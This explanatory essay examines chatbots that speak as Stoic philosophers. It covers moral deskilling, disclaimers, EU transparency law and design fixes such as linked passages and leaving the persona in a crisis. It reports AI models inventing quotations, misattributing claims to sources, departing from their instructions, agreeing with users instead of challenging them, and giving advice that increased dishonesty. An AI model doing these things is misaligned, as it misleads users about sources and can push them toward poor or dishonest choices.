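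Those rates overstate the problem in ordinary use because the researchers chose dilemmas that were likely to expose it. The eight models averaged about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set. A low rate also doesn't always mean a model is consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent.

Lee and colleagues also found that asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced the inaction bias on average, whereas asking it for a tentative answer and then an argument against that answer increased it. This may favour philosopher personas, because one that really reasoned from Stoic doctrine might be more consistent than a plain chatbot, though one that decided first and added the doctrine afterwards might be worse.

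Popular Stoicism recommends acceptance, so a model's usual tendency to favor inaction is hard to spot when it speaks as a Stoic. If a woman asks "Marcus" whether to leave a job she hates, and the chatbot tells her to accept her post and do the work in front of her, the advice could come from Stoicism or from that tendency. She can check by starting a new conversation and asking whether she should stay. If the chatbot says no to both questions, its answers contradict each other and give her no advice to act on.

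### Getting out of practice

Even if the advice is always good, a user who relies on it may gradually get worse at making moral decisions, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People learn to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act on it through repeated practice, and they get less of that practice when they hand the work to a machine.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai develop the argument by contrasting deference with what they call inspiration, in which an adviser gets you to see something for yourself, as the friend did with the mountain bike. They argue that inspiration can make people morally better, whereas a machine that only issues recommendations leaves them no better and unable to work out the next case without it.

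We often lose skills to technology and mostly don't mind, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Vallor replies, and Landes and colleagues agree, that map reading is useful only for getting somewhere, while moral skill is valuable in itself. Someone who could be kind or fair only with a phone to hand would be diminished, even if they always did the right thing.

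There is little direct evidence that relying on these answers weakens people's moral judgment, though the worry is plausible. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that work on this effect, known as moral deskilling, consists mainly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The review cites one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection.

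The Claude conversations show that some people hand over their moral judgement to the AI. Some called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases, in which a user systematically relied on the AI to decide what is right, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but more than one in 10,000.

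Milder cases were more common in the areas where people consult philosopher chatbots. In about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk that the user would come away with distorted beliefs, values or actions. Users also rated such conversations more highly than average. But the researchers distinguish this risk from losing a skill, and they looked at single conversations rather than following users over time. Their results therefore can't show whether someone who asks a chatbot what to do every evening has become worse at deciding or was already bad at it.

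The harm also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Users lose practice at working through problems if they would otherwise have thought carefully or talked to someone wise. But typing out a problem for "Marcus" may make someone reflect more if they would otherwise have sent an angry email straight away. No trial appears to exist that could show which is more common. It would need to give some people an AI adviser for several months, take it away, and then test everyone on new dilemmas.

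Seneca would have agreed that relying on these answers can do harm. In Letter 33, he tells Lucilius that it's shameful for a grown man to get his wisdom from a notebook of other people's sayings. He wants such a man to have something of his own to say instead of repeating Zeno and Cleanthes. A chatbot that followed this letter faithfully would have to discourage its most loyal users from relying on it.

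### Socratic assistants and other benefits

To remedy the loss of practice, Lara and Deckers propose a chatbot that asks questions, which they call a Socratic assistant. Frozen morality is only one of their objections to machines that decide for us. People also disagree about which moral theory such a machine should follow, its designers would make mistakes, and in their view no computer can be a moral agent, because moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity. An assistant that helps people to think avoids most of these problems, because the person still makes the decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, likewise argues that AI would improve on human moral instruction only if it increased people's capacity to decide for themselves.

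Landes and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their distinction between deferring and being inspired. They add that being inspired has a further advantage, because a useful question doesn't have to come from a trustworthy speaker. They imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that the statistics in her latest paper are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could help in the same way without understanding anything about her problem.

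Some philosopher chatbots can help users even when they misattribute their advice. If a made-up remark from "Socrates" prompts a woman who has quarrelled with a colleague to wonder what the colleague would say about it, she has learned something, and the false attribution doesn't undermine what she learned. She would still be wrong to repeat the line as Plato's.

A chatbot called Socrates isn't necessarily Socratic. It may just give tips in an ancient voice, and a chatbot doesn't need a persona to ask searching questions. A Socratic assistant also has to challenge people, and current models seem weakest at this. Kumar and colleagues gave Olmo six attempts at each situation that called for a constructive challenge, and it produced one in only 7.9% of them. A "Socrates" built on a model like that might ask a few gentle questions and then agree with whatever the user said.

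Better training seems to help. The team's most successful method was to train Olmo on those of its own replies that best matched a human adviser's approach, and then to reward it for quality. Experienced advice-givers ranked the resulting model above the original for expected long-term usefulness 56% of the time, but thought it slightly more likely to do harm. Advice that challenges people probably always carries some of that risk, and such advice would be a poor choice for somebody in danger or close to despair.

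Users who want a decision may also find questions maddening. Several of Socrates' contemporaries certainly did.

Some evidence supports Stoic exercises. Albert Ellis and Aaron Beck, who founded the main forms of cognitive therapy, credited the Stoics as an influence. Many trials support cognitive therapy for anxiety and depression, but they tested a modern treatment, usually with a trained therapist. In 2021, Alexander MacLellan and Nazanin Derakshan tested Stoic training more directly on people who worried a lot, and reported that it reduced rumination. Participants in Modern Stoicism's annual Stoic Week report greater wellbeing after seven days of exercises, but they chose to take part and there is no control group.

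People in all these programmes practised exercises such as questioning a first impression or reviewing the day in writing. Most philosopher chatbots offer a conversation instead, so the results may not apply to them. A chatbot that led someone through a written review each evening would be much closer to what the researchers tested. It would also give users practice that they might otherwise lose by relying on its answers.

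The most straightforward benefit is easier access to the texts. The *Discourses* are long and repetitive, and a first-time reader may give up before finding the passage on quarrels. A chatbot can go straight to the subject, explain it in modern English and answer follow-up questions at any hour. If it also gives the reference, as Humanitext is designed to do, users can go on to read the book without the chatbot, though it isn't known how many ever open it.

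## Does telling users that it is an AI solve the problem?

Makers of philosopher chatbots often give users some kind of warning. Linguaporta's Marcus chatbot introduces itself as "a Roman emperor known for my philosophical writings", and small print under the chat says that responses "may include speculation or creative elements". Someone who asks ChatGPT to play Marcus gets a similar first-person answer, along with the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

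Users can't tell from either notice which sentences to doubt. Linguaporta's greeting contains a creative element, the suggestion that Marcus's subjects had read the *Meditations*. He wrote it for himself, and there is no sign that they had read it. The small print applies equally to that claim and to everything else the chatbot writes.

Linguaporta also doesn't use the word "AI" in the greeting, the short biography above it or the small print. Visitors can probably work out that they are talking to an AI, partly because a second note says the app will expire on 31 December 2025 unless extended. ChatGPT's notice makes this clearer, but a user could take "mistakes" to mean wrong dates rather than sentences that Marcus never wrote.

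### The case for make-believe

A chatbot's maker could reply that nobody is fooled, because users know that Marcus Aurelius died in AD 180, just as theatregoers know that the actor on stage isn't Julius Caesar. Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbots as role-players gives this defence some support. On their view, we shouldn't take the character's beliefs and intentions to be the program's own, so a chatbot that says "I remember Sirmium" is delivering a character's line, not making a false report.

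Writers spoke as famous philosophers long before computers existed. Plato made Socrates the main speaker in most of his dialogues and gave himself no lines. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle mentions Socratic conversations alongside mimes, which were short comic sketches, so he, at least, classed them as a kind of imitation. Plato sometimes made the fiction obvious, as in the *Menexenus*, where Socrates recites a speech about Athenian history that includes events more than a decade after his execution.

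Greek and Roman schoolboys learned to write partly through ethopoeia, an exercise in which they composed what a particular person would say in a particular situation. A textbook by Aphthonius, a fourth-century AD teacher, includes a model speech that Niobe, a mythical queen, might give over the bodies of her children. Pupils learned about style and grief from this exercise, and nobody treated their speeches as evidence about Niobe.

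Seneca recommends a practice even closer to consulting a philosopher chatbot. In Letter 11, he tells Lucilius to choose a good man, keep him always in mind and live as if he were watching. He suggests Cato, or Laelius for anyone who finds Cato too stern. Both were long dead. A user who wonders what Marcus Aurelius would think of an angry email is doing roughly what Seneca advised.

But Seneca's Cato only watches, so Lucilius has to work out what Cato would disapprove of from what he knows of Cato's life. This gives him practice in judging for himself, whereas a chatbot does the judging for the user and supplies a finished speech. Seneca also credits the advice to Epicurus in the same letter.

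### Where the pretence stops

The make-believe defence covers who is speaking, but users also need to know how to interpret what he says. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her colleague gets this invented reply: "I remember such men at court. As I once wrote, the best revenge is not to become like the wrongdoer. Go to her alone before you go to the one set over you both."

She will probably take the memory as pretence. The second sentence is a claim about a real book, and it happens to be a fair paraphrase of *Meditations* 6.6. The last sentence is real advice, because she may act on it tomorrow. All three are in the same voice, and knowing that a machine wrote them doesn't help her tell them apart.

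Plato's dialogues have caused this confusion for more than two thousand years. Hardly anyone thinks they are transcripts, yet scholars still disagree about which of the views in them belonged to Socrates. According to Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the philosophers some six centuries later, Socrates heard Plato read the *Lysis* and complained about how many lies the young man was telling about him. (That story is probably made up too.)

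Some historical novelists deal with the problem by dropping the pretence at the end of the book. Marguerite Yourcenar's *Memoirs of Hadrian* (1951) is a long letter from the emperor Hadrian to the young Marcus Aurelius. She added a note on her sources that identifies some of what she had changed or invented. A chatbot conversation has no obvious end where such a note could go, so the maker would have to attach the sources to individual replies.

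A general warning may do little to stop people learning errors from fiction. In 2006, the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students short stories that contained false statements about the world. Students later used some of these statements to answer general-knowledge questions, and warning them that the stories contained errors didn't reduce this. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The study didn't involve chatbots, but the results suggest that marking individual sentences would work better than a general disclaimer.

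### Is it deception?

In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher James Mahon gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false.

A philosopher chatbot may meet only part of this definition. If it leads the woman to believe that Marcus wrote a line he never wrote, it has caused a false belief. But if Shanahan and colleagues are right, the program did not intend to mislead her. The operator may not have intended to either. An operator who has the model quote passages from memory and never checks them is careless, but one who knows that some are invented and wants customers to think they are genuine is deceiving those customers.

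The woman has the same false belief in both cases, so a maker can truthfully deny deceiving anybody and still have misled users about what Marcus Aurelius wrote.

Ancient works issued under false names raise the same problem. Iamblichus, a late biographer of Pythagoras, praises the philosopher's followers for crediting their own writings to him and claiming no glory for themselves. Members of the school may have understood this as a convention, but outsiders who came across the books had no reason to doubt that Pythagoras wrote them.

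In the fourth century, somebody composed letters between Seneca and St Paul. Some scholars suspect they began as a school exercise, which would have been harmless in the classroom. But Jerome cited the letters when he included Seneca in his catalogue of Christian writers, and many medieval readers thought them genuine. Chatbot replies could lose their AI label much faster, since users can copy and paste the text without it.

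Galen, Marcus Aurelius's doctor, describes seeing a book on sale in Rome under his name that he hadn't written. An educated customer read the first two lines and said the style wasn't Galen's. Most customers couldn't have done that, and telling them that forgeries existed wouldn't have helped them choose a book. So Galen wrote *On My Own Books*, a guide to what he had written.

### What happens when people know the source

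People may be no less likely to follow advice, even bad advice, when they know it comes from an AI. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) tested this with a game in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, so they can lie without anyone finding out. Honest reports would average 3.5.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI advice encouraging dishonesty, source not disclosed | 4.59 |
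| AI advice encouraging dishonesty, source disclosed | 4.61 |

Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no detectable difference. An earlier paper, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), found similar results with GPT-2, which is very primitive by today's standards. GPT-2's advice raised the average report by 18% when participants didn't know the source, and it still increased dishonesty when they did.

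Advice from an AI to be honest had no detectable effect in either experiment. Participants stood to gain from lying, so the dishonest advice may have worked by giving them an excuse. The results are therefore more relevant to users who are looking for permission, such as a man who hopes "Epictetus" will tell him that he needn't apologise to his sister, than to users who don't know what to do.

Labels made little difference to political persuasion either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74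 percentage points, with no significant difference among the three groups. However, "expert AI model" is a flattering description, and a label that warned of errors might have had more effect.

A label can even increase trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, using eye-tracking, questionnaires and interviews. Each student saw AI-written replies to social media posts, half of which were about personal and emotional matters, as well as news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw simple labels, and a third saw detailed ones. On the replies, the simple label was "AI social bots", and the detailed one added that a large language model powered the account.

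With simple labels, students paid more attention to the bots and trusted them more, but they trusted the news posts less and were less willing to share them. Detailed labels slightly reduced trust in the bots and strongly reduced sharing of the news. The students who used the internet least benefited most from the simple labels. Each group had only about 20 students, so these differences are imprecise. An "AI" label may also be more reassuring in China, where surveys find much higher trust in AI than in the United States. Still, makers can't assume that a label will make users more cautious.

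These findings fit with Landes and colleagues' study, where advice influenced people by similar amounts whether it was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher. But disclosure has other purposes besides making people less willing to follow advice, and that effect would be bad if the advice were good.

None of these experiments measured whether a notice changes what users attribute to the philosopher. A better test for philosopher chatbots would be to ask users afterwards which sentences the philosopher wrote and whether his philosophy supports the recommendation. A notice would have worked if it stopped the woman from crediting the idea to Marcus without evidence, even if she was still just as willing to speak to her colleague.

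### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires makers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the current text, which contains several duties. The table shows which of them apply to a text chatbot that plays Marcus Aurelius.

| Duty | In force since | Does it apply to the chatbot's replies? |
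|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
| Label deep fakes | 2 August 2026 | No, because the definition covers only images, audio and video |
| Label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | No, if only the user who asked can see the reply |

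The later date for older systems comes from an amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

EU rules don't require makers to tell users that a chatbot is an AI if this is obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. An average user must have "almost no doubt left", and makers can't rely on the exception if the general public, including children and other vulnerable people, can use the system. A maker therefore probably couldn't rely on it just because a chatbot speaks as an emperor who users know is dead. Linguaporta's screen would probably fall short of the Commission's standard if the company offered it in the EU today.

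The Commission also says that a notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough. One prominent notice at the start will usually do, but riskier conversations, such as those involving health advice or emotional distress, are likely to need reminders. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks what it is. A persona prompt that told the model never to break character would conflict with this requirement.

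The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission approved the text in July and said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only once every language version was ready. Its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

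National authorities do most of the enforcement, which has barely begun. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), reported that Poland's office, the first complete national one in the EU, started work on 28 October. It also reported that common technical standards for marking AI content were unfinished.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a maker with sales of €50,000 a year could be fined at most €1,500.

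None of these duties covers attribution to an author. A maker could display "You are interacting with an AI system" above a quotation that Marcus never wrote and still meet the duty to inform users. The machine-readable marking wouldn't reveal the error either, because it shows only that an AI generated the text. That could help someone who later finds the reply in a message and has the right software. The Commission says makers needn't keep a full record of where content came from, and even such a record would usually cover a file's history, not which ideas came from the *Meditations*.

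The rules on deep fakes come closer to addressing this problem, because the Commission asks whether content falsely appears authentic, regardless of what its maker intended. They could cover a fake recording of a living philosopher giving advice, but they would not cover the same words as text.

Consumer law may be more useful. The Commission points out that separate EU rules prohibit misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. A maker who advertised that its chatbot never invents quotations could presumably break those rules if the chatbot regularly did so. A maker who promised nothing about accuracy would face less legal risk, which creates an odd incentive not to make such promises.

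### Which designs correct which mistakes

A user can wrongly think that a person wrote the reply, that Marcus said what is in it, or that his philosophy supports the advice. The table compares a notice with five other designs.

| Design | A person wrote it | Marcus said it | His philosophy supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI | Corrects this | No help | No help |
| Third-person wording | Helps a little | Makes the claim easier to check | No help |
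| Linked passages | No help | Corrects this for cited lines | Helps users who read the passage |
| Separating text from inference | No help | Corrects this if the labels are right | Helps most here |
| Admitting when the texts are silent | No help | Prevents some invented lines | Prevents some false support |
| Leaving the voice in a crisis | Corrects this | Corrects this for those replies | Corrects this for those replies |

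These are judgements about what each design could do, since nobody has compared them in an experiment with philosopher chatbots.

#### Third-person wording and linked passages

A chatbot that speaks in the third person says "Marcus writes that anger is weakness" instead of "I have written that anger is weakness". It is no longer pretending to be anyone, and invented memories of life at court would look out of place. The sentence may still be false, but it is now an ordinary claim about a book, so users have a reason to ask where in the book it appears.

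A link shows users where a chatbot's advice comes from if it opens the passage itself, with the sentences before and after it. Humanitext's retrieval system already lets users check the passages behind an answer. A chatbot's maker could also use ordinary software, without AI, to compare everything in quotation marks with a stored translation and block any line that isn't there. That would catch invented quotations but not bad paraphrases.

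Links can't show that a passage applies to the user's problem. In *Meditations* 11.18, Marcus tells himself to correct people kindly, without reproach and without playing to bystanders. This clearly supports speaking gently to the colleague. Whether it also supports speaking to her in private depends on the translation, because the Greek seems to be damaged at that point. The passage doesn't cover going to a manager.

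#### Separating text from inference

A chatbot could make these differences visible by labelling each sentence. Here is an invented reply to the woman with the quarrel.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Marcus tells himself to correct people kindly and without playing to bystanders (*Meditations* 11.18). | Paraphrase, with a link |
| On that view, you would talk to your colleague before complaining about her. | Inference from the text |
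| Marcus had no manager, and he gives no advice on when to involve one. | The text is silent |
| Bring the emails that show who did what. | General advice, not from Marcus |

The woman can now see that the suggestion to talk first is based on a plausible reading of Marcus, and that the part about the emails came from the model. She can reject the inference without rejecting the passage. Labels on every sentence would be tiresome in a long conversation, so a maker might use colours instead, or show the labels only when the user taps a sentence.

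The labels are only as reliable as the person or model assigning them, and a model that labels its own sentences can mislabel an inference as a paraphrase. The chatbot's maker could have a classicist check a random sample of labels, then publish the error rate. If the classicist found no errors in 200 labels, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%. That figure would be much more informative to users than a notice that responses may contain mistakes.

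#### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Limits that keep a chatbot honest can also make it dull, as the National Gallery of Denmark found with its chatbot of a sculptor. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (Engstrøm and Løvlie, 2025) compares several ways of handling those limits at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen, where most visitors walked past a display of mannequins representing nineteenth-century workers on strike.

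The researchers used ChatGPT to give the mannequins voices. All three personas had historical material from the museum, but they had different instructions for questions the material didn't cover. "Lars" had to say he knew nothing about the subject and ask for another question. "Jørgen" had to steer the conversation to something the material did cover. "Erik" had no instructions for such questions.

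Ten people tried the chatbots, eight aged 12 to 28 and two from the museum's education team. They mostly asked about the workers' feelings, opinions and daily lives. Lars couldn't say what his favourite food was or whether he had any pets. Most participants preferred Erik, who was more expressive. The two museum employees had worried beforehand about false information, but they also much preferred Erik and soon grew frustrated with Lars.

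The researchers found no factual errors in the answers to 108 questions, so the test gives no evidence that Lars's restrictions made him more accurate. But the personas departed from their instructions ten times, and in several sessions they wrongly attributed information to the museum's sources. A chatbot's statement that a line comes from the *Meditations* is therefore poor evidence that it does, unless the user can open the passage.

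In a second round, three 14-year-old girls talked to "Mads", based on the hero of a historical novel, and "Jens", based on factual articles. They preferred personal stories to general descriptions of the period, though they liked the stories to include facts. They couldn't clearly say how the two personas differed, partly because the chatbot sometimes made up a family life for Jens.

These tests were small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. The participants also wanted a lively museum visit, not advice. The dilemma is probably worse for a philosopher chatbot. Erik is an invented worker, so a chatbot can make up a favourite food for him, but doing the same for "Marcus" misrepresents a real man.

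Jørgen suggests a compromise, provided that the chatbot admits the gap before changing the subject. If asked about caring for elderly parents, it could say that the *Meditations* has no advice on this, and that the nearest passage is probably 1.17, where Marcus is thankful that his mother spent her last years with him. That answer is honest and still gives the user something to think about. It may also interest them more than Lars's stock reply, though the museum's report doesn't say how much participants liked Jørgen.

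Engstrøm and Løvlie propose another solution, making the fiction more obvious. Some of their students built a Viking sorceress for the National Museum of Denmark who told visitors' fortunes, and few people would take a fortune as historical fact. They also suggest letting visitors question characters who disagree, such as members of rival political factions. A philosopher chatbot could similarly have a Stoic and an Epicurean argue about the woman's quarrel. She would see that each answer was an interpretation, but she would still need references to know whether either was fair.

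#### Leaving the voice in a crisis

Engagement matters much less when a user mentions suicide, violence at home or a medical emergency. The chatbot should then say that it is an AI, stop speaking as Seneca and give plain advice on getting help. This also keeps it from attributing modern safety advice to him. The change should be gentle, because a sudden switch to official language could make someone in distress feel rejected.

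The maker shouldn't rely on the persona prompt alone to make the chatbot drop the philosopher's voice. A separate program could check each message for signs of danger, so that the decision doesn't depend on a model that has been told to stay in character. The advice has to change as well as the voice, because experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery does about as much harm in a neutral style.

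Some messages will be hard to classify. A student writing an essay and a person in despair could both ask "Seneca" when it is reasonable to end one's life. Answering in character could harm the person in despair, while refusing to discuss the subject would be useless to the student. The chatbot could instead drop the persona and ask why the user wants to know before discussing Seneca's views.
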